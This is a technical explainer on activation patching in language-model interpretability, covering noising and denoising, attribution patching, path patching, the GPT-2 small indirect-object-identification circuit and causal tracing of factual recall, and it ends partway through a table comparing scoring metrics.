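# Activation patching and first-order attribution: measuring how much a model component matters

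## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts, and researchers there use it mainly on language models. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, copies the internal values of one part from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. This gives one number per part. The parts are easy to rank by this number, but it is harder to interpret because the parts affect each other as well as the output.

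### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information through the text by bringing to each position a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. The MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately.

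None of these components overwrites the vector at its position. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take that sum as their input. After the last layer the model rescales the sum to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, a study of the chat model Llama-2, write this in one line:

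next-token probabilities = softmax( W_U · Norm( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ) )

Here r₁ to rₙ are the vectors that the components add to the residual stream at the last position, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 1,057 such components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP layers.

Most of what makes patching difficult is already in that line. The r's are summed, so it makes sense to speak of one component's contribution, but the terms are not independent. A head in layer 20 computes its term from a stream to which every component in layers 1 to 19 has already added, so changing one early term can alter hundreds of later ones. Normalisation and softmax then transform the total nonlinearly, so the same vector can shift the final probabilities a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other terms.

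### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to the method, set out six steps:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in a key fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which components to patch, for instance the outputs of the MLP layers.
3. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations, the values that its components output. This is the source run.
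4. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value. This is the destination run. Everything after the overwritten component recomputes from the altered residual stream.
5. Read the output, here the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
6. Repeat for every component of interest.

Suppose the Louvre prompt is the source and the Colosseum prompt is the destination. If copying one MLP layer's output raises "Paris" and lowers "Rome", that output carries information that differs between the two landmarks and that the answer depends on. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that responds only to the language or to the request for a location outputs much the same in either run, and patching it has little effect. If the source were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same sweep would find the components that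 track the language but miss those that track the landmark.

This control over what varies is the main advantage of patching over ablation. Ablation, the older technique, sets a component's output to zero, which removes everything the component was doing.

A researcher can patch anything from the whole residual stream at one layer and position down to a single neuron. A full sweep at the level of detail of Wang and colleagues' decomposition takes about a thousand patched runs for each pair of prompts.

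Step 5 requires a single number, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Some studies instead use the log-odds of the right answer against all other answers combined.

### Noising, denoising and the normalised score

Most experiments use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Researchers can copy activations in either direction. In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and look for patches that restore the behaviour. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and look for patches that break it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring the importance of components.

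The two directions are asymmetric, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda call underrated and illustrate with logic gates. Suppose the right output needs both A and B to carry their clean values, as in an AND gate. Denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the output. Now suppose that A or B alone is enough, as in an OR gate. Denoising either one restores the output, but noising either one does nothing, because the other is still clean. A sweep in the wrong direction can therefore give both components a score of zero even though the output depends only on them. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head that needs the output of an earlier one behaves like the AND gate, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like the OR gate.

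Raw changes are hard to compare across prompts. A shift of 2 in the logit difference is most of the story if the clean and corrupted runs differ by 3, and a small part of it if they differ by 12. The common remedy is to divide by the gap. For denoising:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For noising, the numerator is clean − patched. In both cases, 0 means that the patch didn't change the output and 1 means that it moved the output across the whole gap. The score can also be negative, if the patch pushes the output away from the target, or above 1, if it pushes the output past the target. When the two runs hardly differ, dividing by the tiny gap turns a small change into a large score. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which uses the denoising formula on Qwen2.5-7B, drops pairs with a small denominator for this reason and keeps 229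 of 256 pairs in one of its tasks.

A component can score 1 under denoising even when the behaviour also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour completely, which gives a score of 1. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing, even though the circuit cannot work without the head. The neuron's saved value already includes the head's contribution, because it was computed in a run where the head was clean. Any late component's saved value likewise reflects the clean earlier results that fed into it.

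Redundancy can also make scores add up to more than 1. In the OR gate, A and B each score 1 under denoising, for a total of 2. Some components push the model away from the right answer, so the positive scores of the others can add up to more than 1 even when the measurements are correct.

### A network with two components

In an example small enough to calculate by hand, component A writes a number a to the residual stream. Component B reads the stream and writes 2·max(0, a − 1), which is 0 until a passes 1 and then increases by 2 for every further unit of a. The output is the sum of the two values.

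In the clean run a is 3, so B writes 4 and the output is 7. In the corrupted run a is 0, so B writes 0 and the output is 0, which makes the gap between the two outputs 7.

We denoise A by setting a to 3 in the corrupted run. B then recomputes from the 3 in the stream and writes 4, so the output is 7. This is A's full effect, the change in output when we patch one component and let everything downstream recompute. If we patch A again but hold B at the 0 it wrote in the corrupted run, the output is 3. This is A's direct effect, the part of the change that comes from A's own term in the final sum. For B the two effects are equal because nothing comes after it. Copying B's 4 into the corrupted run, where A still writes 0, gives an output of 4.

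Attribution patching estimates the full effect with less compute. It multiplies the slope of the output by the change in activation instead of running the patch. Here, a changes by 3. At the corrupted run, where a is 0, B is inactive and the output rises by 1 for each unit of a, so the estimate is 3. At the clean run, the output rises by 3 for each unit of a, 1 directly and 2 through B, so the estimate is 9. The true effect is 7, so neither estimate is close.

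| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Direct effect | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient estimate at the corrupted run | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient estimate at the clean run | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The full effects sum to 11, although there are only 7 units to explain, because the 4 units that travel from A through B count towards both scores. After normalisation, A scores 1 and B scores 4/7, about 0.57. B's score is correct, since removing B removes more than half of the clean output.

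The direct effects do sum to the gap, because each unit of output counts once, under the component that wrote it. But A's direct effect leaves out what A contributes by setting B off. A's importance is 7 if the aim is to predict what happens when someone changes A and lets the rest of the network react, and 3 if the aim is to divide the output among the components that wrote it. In a real transformer, even the direct effects sum only approximately to the gap, because normalisation comes between the sum of the components' outputs and the logits.

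Noising gives the same full and direct effects in this network because the input reaches the output only through A and the last step is plain addition. Transformers don't have this structure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries information around every component, so a patched component's output joins a stream that still carries information from the destination prompt. Later components combine the two nonlinearly, so the score depends on which run is patched.

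### Three meanings of "first-order"

Writers on patching use "first-order" for at least three different simplifications, and a method can make any one of them without the others.

The phrase can mean ignoring effects that pass through other components. Wang and colleagues use it this way: they call their patching of Llama-2 first-order because it leaves out whatever a component does to the outputs of the rest. In the example this is the 3 for A. Nothing about it is small or approximate. They swap in the component's actual value from the other run, and they also swap many components together. Their reason for cutting the indirect effects is that they want to treat each component's contribution as a separate piece of evidence, so that the pieces can add up. (In this report's terms it is direct-only patching.)

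In calculus, a first-order approximation uses the gradient to estimate a finite change, so f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·Δ, and drops the higher-order terms. Attribution patching is first-order in this sense. Unlike direct-only patching, it includes the route through B, using B's slope at the point where the gradient is taken. At the corrupted run, the estimate of 3 equals A's direct effect only because B's slope happens to be zero there. At the clean run, the estimate is 9, while the direct effect is still 3.

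The error comes from the bend in B. As a goes from 0 to 3, the output has slope 1 for the first third of the way and slope 3 for the rest. The average slope is 7/3, and multiplying it by the change in a gives the exact change in output, 7. A method called integrated gradients averages gradients along the straight line between two inputs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, interpret it as an average of the causal effects of very small steps. It requires several gradient computations, while attribution patching needs one.

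Scoring components one at a time is also a simplification, even when every score is exact. In the example, patching A and B together moves the output by 7, but their full effects sum to 11. The sum can also be too small. In the AND gate, denoising A or B alone has no effect, but denoising both fully restores the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every pair and every larger group within the set. For A and B in the example, the correction is 7 − 11 = −4. Scoring components one at a time doesn't reveal these corrections, and measuring them all is infeasible at scale because 1,057 components form 558,096 pairs, not counting larger groups.

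### Origins and other names

Causal mediation analysis, which predates its use on neural networks, studies how a treatment produces its outcome through intermediate variables, or mediators. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease partly through the aspirin and partly by other routes. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) credits Robins and Greenland (1992) with formally separating these effects, which they called "pure", and Pearl (2001) with the term "natural".

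Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the parts of a model through which a change in the input affects the output. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In their worked example, the ratio is about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raises it to about 13.1. To measure one neuron's part in this change, they used what is now called activation patching. They kept the "nurse" prompt as the input and set the neuron to the value it takes on the "man" prompt.

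"Direct effect" means different things in mediation analysis and in patching studies of transformers. In mediation analysis, it is the effect of the input that bypasses the mediator. If B is the mediator in the two-component network, switching the input from corrupted to clean while holding B at 0 moves the output by 3. This direct effect comes entirely from A. In patching studies of transformers, B's direct effect is the effect of B's own term in the final sum, which is 4.

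Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of components' separate effects with the effect of patching those components together. For attention heads, tested on a set of pronoun sentences, the two differed by at most 11.3% across five sizes of GPT-2. For neurons, tested on sentences about professions, the gap was much larger. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce one another.

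Some of that gap must come from the scale. A ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each supplied a tenth of the logit change in the nurse example, each alone would raise the ratio by about 57%, an effect of 0.57. Their individual effects would sum to 5.7, against a joint effect of 92.6, even with no reinforcement between them in the logits. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to the choice of metric, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

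A second line of work, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, started the same year. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their candidate algorithm works out how two words are related ("dance" implies "move") and reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores that relation at some location, then swapping the vector there between two examples should flip the answer exactly when the relations differ. They called this swap an interchange intervention.

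They considered 36 locations, picked the most promising and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts on several subsets, the largest of which had 98 examples. The expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples arising by chance is less than one in a hundred million, so the match is real, though it covers a small part of the data. The test is also stricter than a patching score because it requires a particular output after each swap, while a score only measures how far the output moved.

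*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later brought both lines of work, along with several methods related to patching, into one mathematical framework. Activation patching still has several other names. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. "Resample ablation" usually means noising. "Causal tracing" can mean either denoising in general or a variant that corrupts the prompt with random noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term.

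## Completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 small

A patching score ranks components but doesn't show how they connect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the connections for one small behaviour. (They are a different group from the one that studied Llama-2, although both have a first author named Wang.) Their model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it sentences like this one:

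"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right next word is "Mary". The researchers called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary receives the drink, so she is the indirect object (IO), and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of John, and END is the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

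The researchers made the prompts by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. The score is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

The logit difference ignores every word in the vocabulary except the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. On a similar dataset, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the right name was more likely than the wrong one in about 99% of prompts but was the model's top prediction in only about 91%. Ignoring the other words also has a benefit, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) point out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the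 model produce a name but not choose between the two, so it gets a score of zero.

### What each contrast isolates

There are several ways to build the second prompt.

| Second prompt | Which name occurs twice | Where that name first occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Mary instead of John | first place instead of second |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Mary instead of John | second place, as before |
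| "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | none | nowhere |

The first two prompts swap the names, one only at the last mention and the other throughout. Both make "John" the right answer, so the logit difference changes sign. Some name still occurs twice, so a head that signals only that a name is repeated has the same output on the original and swapped prompts, and patching it has no effect. Swapping names therefore isolates the heads that track which name the model should output.

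The third prompt is an "ABC" prompt, which has the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer. Patching from it removes all the information the model has computed about the names, including that one of them occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts for most of their experiments because they wanted to find the heads that detect the repetition.

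They also used the ABC prompts to knock out heads. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, replacing the output with its average over ABC prompts built from the same template. This keeps what is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, and removes what varies, such as which name. Averaging over IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every IOI prompt repeats a name, and the average would still contain a signal for that repetition.

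### Path patching

A head's full effect combines all the routes by which a change in the head can reach the model's output. Path patching measures one route at a time, from a chosen attention head (the sender) to a chosen receiver, which is either an input of some later heads or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on its ABC partner, and save the output of every head in both runs.
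2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its ABC output. Freeze every other head at its clean output, so that the change can't travel through any of them.
3. In this run, record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more. Leave the sender alone, set the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Subtract the resulting logit difference from the clean one, and average over many pairs of prompts (more than 200 in this study).

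If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is nearly the sender's direct effect, but it also includes changes that pass from the sender through an MLP to the output, because the MLP layers recompute in step 2. In the two-component network described earlier, path patching from A to the output would give 3 if B were an attention head and 7 if B were an MLP. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later gave the method a general formulation.

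### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues began at the output and patched the path from each head at END to the final residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) strongly lowered the logit difference. These three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend from END to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

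"John" is also a name, so something must direct the name movers to "Mary". An attention head compares a query, computed at its own position, with a key from each position up to its own, then copies information from the matching positions using a third vector, the value. The researchers took the name movers' queries as the receiver and tried every earlier head as the sender. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 lowered the logit difference. These heads attend mainly from END to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The researchers call them S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject.

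*MURANO* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such experiments, repeated the analysis and ranked the same three name movers highest. It confirmed the link to the S-inhibition heads for only two of them. Patching the queries through those heads lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for 9.6.

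The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by sending the name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, this time with ordinary activation patching, from prompts that altered one signal or both. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

| Repeated name in the source prompt | First occurs where "John" did | First occurs where "Mary" did |
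|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum fits these values well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

The position variable is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. The token variable is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name. Both signals matter, position more than twice as much as token. Their effects are nearly additive, with an average error of 7% of the unpatched score.

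The same table shows how much a score depends on the contrast. Swapping the two names throughout the prompt leaves the position signal unchanged, and patching the four heads then lowers the logit difference by 1.78. Changing only the last mention inverts both signals, and patching the same heads then lowers the logit difference by 6.71.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and not the first, so something earlier in the model must write the position signal at the second "John". Path patching with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver identified four heads that act at S2. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", here "went". They are induction heads, a type already known from other work. When a token occurs a second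 time, an induction head attends to the token that followed its first occurrence.

An induction head can find "went" only if that position contains the information that "John" came just before. Path patching into the induction heads' keys identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. These are previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position.

Another patching experiment supports the claim that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching them from prompts with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The researchers did not work out how induction heads, better known for predicting the next token of a repeated sequence, come to carry position information.

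With further path patching, into the keys of the S-inhibition heads, the researchers found three more heads, whose attention was less clear-cut. They added head 0.10 to the duplicate-token group and heads 5.8 and 5.9 to the induction heads. The last column below gives the circuit's logit difference after the researchers knocked out the whole group.

| Group | Heads | Role | Score without the group |
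|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the word after the first "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to the word after the first and pass on the position | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry the position and the name to END and turn the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
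| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |

These values come from the appendix, which gives 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the main text implies 3.10. With either figure, the circuit depends far more on the S-inhibition heads than on the name movers that write the answer, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, take over when the name movers are missing. Including these backups, the circuit has 26 heads.

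### Heads that lower the score

Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two heads lower it in the normal run. Like name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they write a vector that lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer, instead of raising it. In the copying test with the sign flipped, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

It is odd that training would produce heads that make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads hedge the model's predictions, because being confidently wrong incurs a high loss in training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more general account, in which both heads lower the logits of tokens that earlier components already predict and that also occur earlier in the text. On IOI prompts, the right answer is usually such a token.

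Whether a sweep can find negative heads depends on the score. In a denoising experiment with ABC prompts, the researcher copies the clean output of head 10.7 into a run where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.0005. The head lowers that probability, but it is already so close to zero that the change is tiny. Zhang and Nanda found neither negative head when they scored this experiment by probability, but they could detect both with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

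### Three tests of the circuit

Tracing paths gives a list of heads and a proposed explanation of what they do. To test the list, Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference when only the heads in a circuit C work normally and all the others are mean-ablated. They treated each head at each position as a separate unit, so a head in the circuit works normally only at the position where it has its role. For the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56. C∖K means the circuit without the heads in a set K.

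**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The value was 0.46, or 13% of F(M), so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. This is weaker evidence for the circuit than it may seem, because the researchers also built a simpler circuit that scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1. The simpler circuit left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less clear-cut heads. Later work has found other problems with faithfulness scores, including their sensitivity to the method of ablation.

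**Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two redundant mechanisms, like A and B in the OR gate. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. The omission shows up when a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then fails and the model doesn't. The criterion is therefore:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

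A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. Every gap was small. The simpler circuit did clearly worse on these tests, which was the main argument for including the extra heads. The researchers then searched for subsets with large gaps by building K one head at a time, choosing heads with large effects, and the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's score. The circuit therefore fails the criterion, which covers every subset. One set from this search contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Sets that mix groups like this are hard to interpret, so the search gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

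**Minimality** asks whether every head v in the circuit is needed:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some subset K of C that doesn't contain v.

The test includes the set K because some heads are redundant. A backup head has little effect until the heads it backs up are removed, so a fair test removes those first. Every head passed, meaning that removing it changed the score by at least 1% of F(M) for some K. This threshold is low, and the researchers could choose K separately for each head. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passed with a K for which removing the head raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

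The MLP layers run normally in all of these tests, but they matter for the task. The full model's logit difference fell to −1.1 when all MLP layers after the first were knocked out. The circuit describes how information about the names moves between positions, but it doesn't explain what the MLPs do with that information.

A prediction from the circuit did hold up. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An inserted sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

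### What a single sweep finds

Zhang and Nanda later patched each of the 144 heads once, which is the experiment most people would try first, and listed the heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They used denoising and changed only the last mention of the name. With the logit difference as the score, heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 passed the threshold with positive effects, and 10.7 and 11.10 passed it with negative effects. All seven belong to the published circuit, but the sweep missed two of the three name movers, all the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and every backup head.

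Then they replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones and left the last mention unchanged. This sweep found all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads. Together, the two sweeps found nine of the 26 heads.

The direction of patching matters as much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in both directions with ABC prompts in 2026. In the table, a positive value means the head helps the right answer, and the rank is out of 144 heads.

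| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

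Denoising gives higher scores to heads at the end of the chain, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, because the saved output of 9.9 already carries the name "Mary". Restoring only 3.0 has no effect, since the rest of the run still has no repeated name. Noising identifies the early heads, but it makes 9.9 look minor and gives 9.6 the third-lowest score in the model. Someone who ran only this sweep would probably conclude that 9.6 harms the task.

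A sweep in both directions would have found most of the important heads, but it couldn't have shown that head 8.6 acts through the queries of the name movers, or that head 5.5 depends on information written by 4.11. Those findings required path patching and a close look at each head's attention pattern.

### The circuit as a reference case

Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and found a similarly small set of heads acting on the output, though not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the backward tracing on GPT-2 medium and also found mover, inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads.

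In 2026, researchers still test methods and predictions against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, although the model is now very old and nobody studies it for its abilities. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes IOI as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and checks six automatic methods against the published head groups. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses the name movers, backup heads and negative heads to test predictions about what happens when several heads are removed together. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit for an outside test because other people had already established each head's role.

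The 26-head circuit is known to be incomplete, so a method that finds a head outside this answer key may be right. The circuit is also so well known that an AI agent that reports the right heads may have read about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups and gives head numbers, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of it was done.

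## Recalling facts: how the contrast and the score change the result

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching they called causal tracing to look for where a language model stores facts. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Unlike most of the name-completion experiments, causal tracing creates the corrupted run with random noise instead of a second prompt, uses the probability of the right answer as the score, and often patches ten layers at once. When other researchers changed these choices, they got noticeably different results for the same model.

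### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which both runs use the same prompt. For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise's standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings. They then restore the clean value at one layer and one token position, and the score is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

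Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the stream in the last layers at the end of the prompt also raised it, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was that the effect also peaked at the subject, more than 30 layers before the output.

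The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have written, so this result doesn't show which component supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, around layer 17, and the effect of restoring attention outputs reached only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its effect peaked at about 8 points around layer 32.

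Meng and colleagues also froze the MLPs at the subject token at their noised values and then restored the residual stream there. Restoring an early layer no longer helped, but restoring a later one still did. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers read the subject's name and write facts about it into the stream, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

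The most effective MLP window varies from fact to fact, which the averages don't show. When the researchers picked the best window for each fact separately, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. The best window isn't always on the last subject token. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows". Traces of four other models, from GPT-2 medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, had the same broad shape, with peaks at different layers.

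### Noise or a different landmark

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, corrupting prompts either with the noise or with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of the same length. They collected 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and patched windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stood out under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. GPT-2 large gave a similar result.

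Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms because such embeddings don't occur in training. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task, where the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts. Token replacement keeps this pattern but switches the two names. With noise on the second "John", the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

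A split is perhaps to be expected when the model can't tell which name occurs twice, but the next result is harder to explain. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, the model recovered fully under token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about halfway under noise (0.49). They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that the results from noise are illusions.

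Another, simpler reason for the difference may be that the two corruptions remove different information. The Colosseum prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda's guide make this easier to see. The table compares the Louvre and Italian versions with another of the guide's contrasts and with the noised version.

| Clean prompt | Corrupted input | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | the component carries information about which landmark it is |
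| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | the component carries information about the language |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | the component helps select which fact about the landmark to recall |
| "The Colosseum is in" | the same words, with noise on "The Colosseum" | the component carries any useful information about the subject |

The Colosseum and the Louvre are both famous buildings in European capitals. If an MLP layer adds "famous building" or "in Europe" to the residual stream, its output is much the same for both, so patching from one prompt to the other attributes no effect to it. Noise can wipe out that shared information, and restoring the layer then raises the probability of "Rome" and other European cities. The Louvre prompt is therefore better for finding where the model distinguishes one landmark from another, while noise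 is better for finding where it processes the subject at all, provided that the noise doesn't disrupt anything else.

Neither explanation predicts which corruption will give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda found the opposite pattern on addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise to them. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

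In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the score, replacing "45" with "01" identified five attention heads, four of which earlier studies had found by more thorough methods. Using noise instead identified eight heads, including only three of those five.

The amount of noise also affects the result. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same spread as the embeddings, instead of three times that spread, hardly lowered the probability, so there was almost nothing to restore. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers seldom used noise by 2024.

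### Probability, log-probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The choice of score affects the result because softmax is not linear. Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and changes no other logit.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.99 | 2 |
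| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2 |

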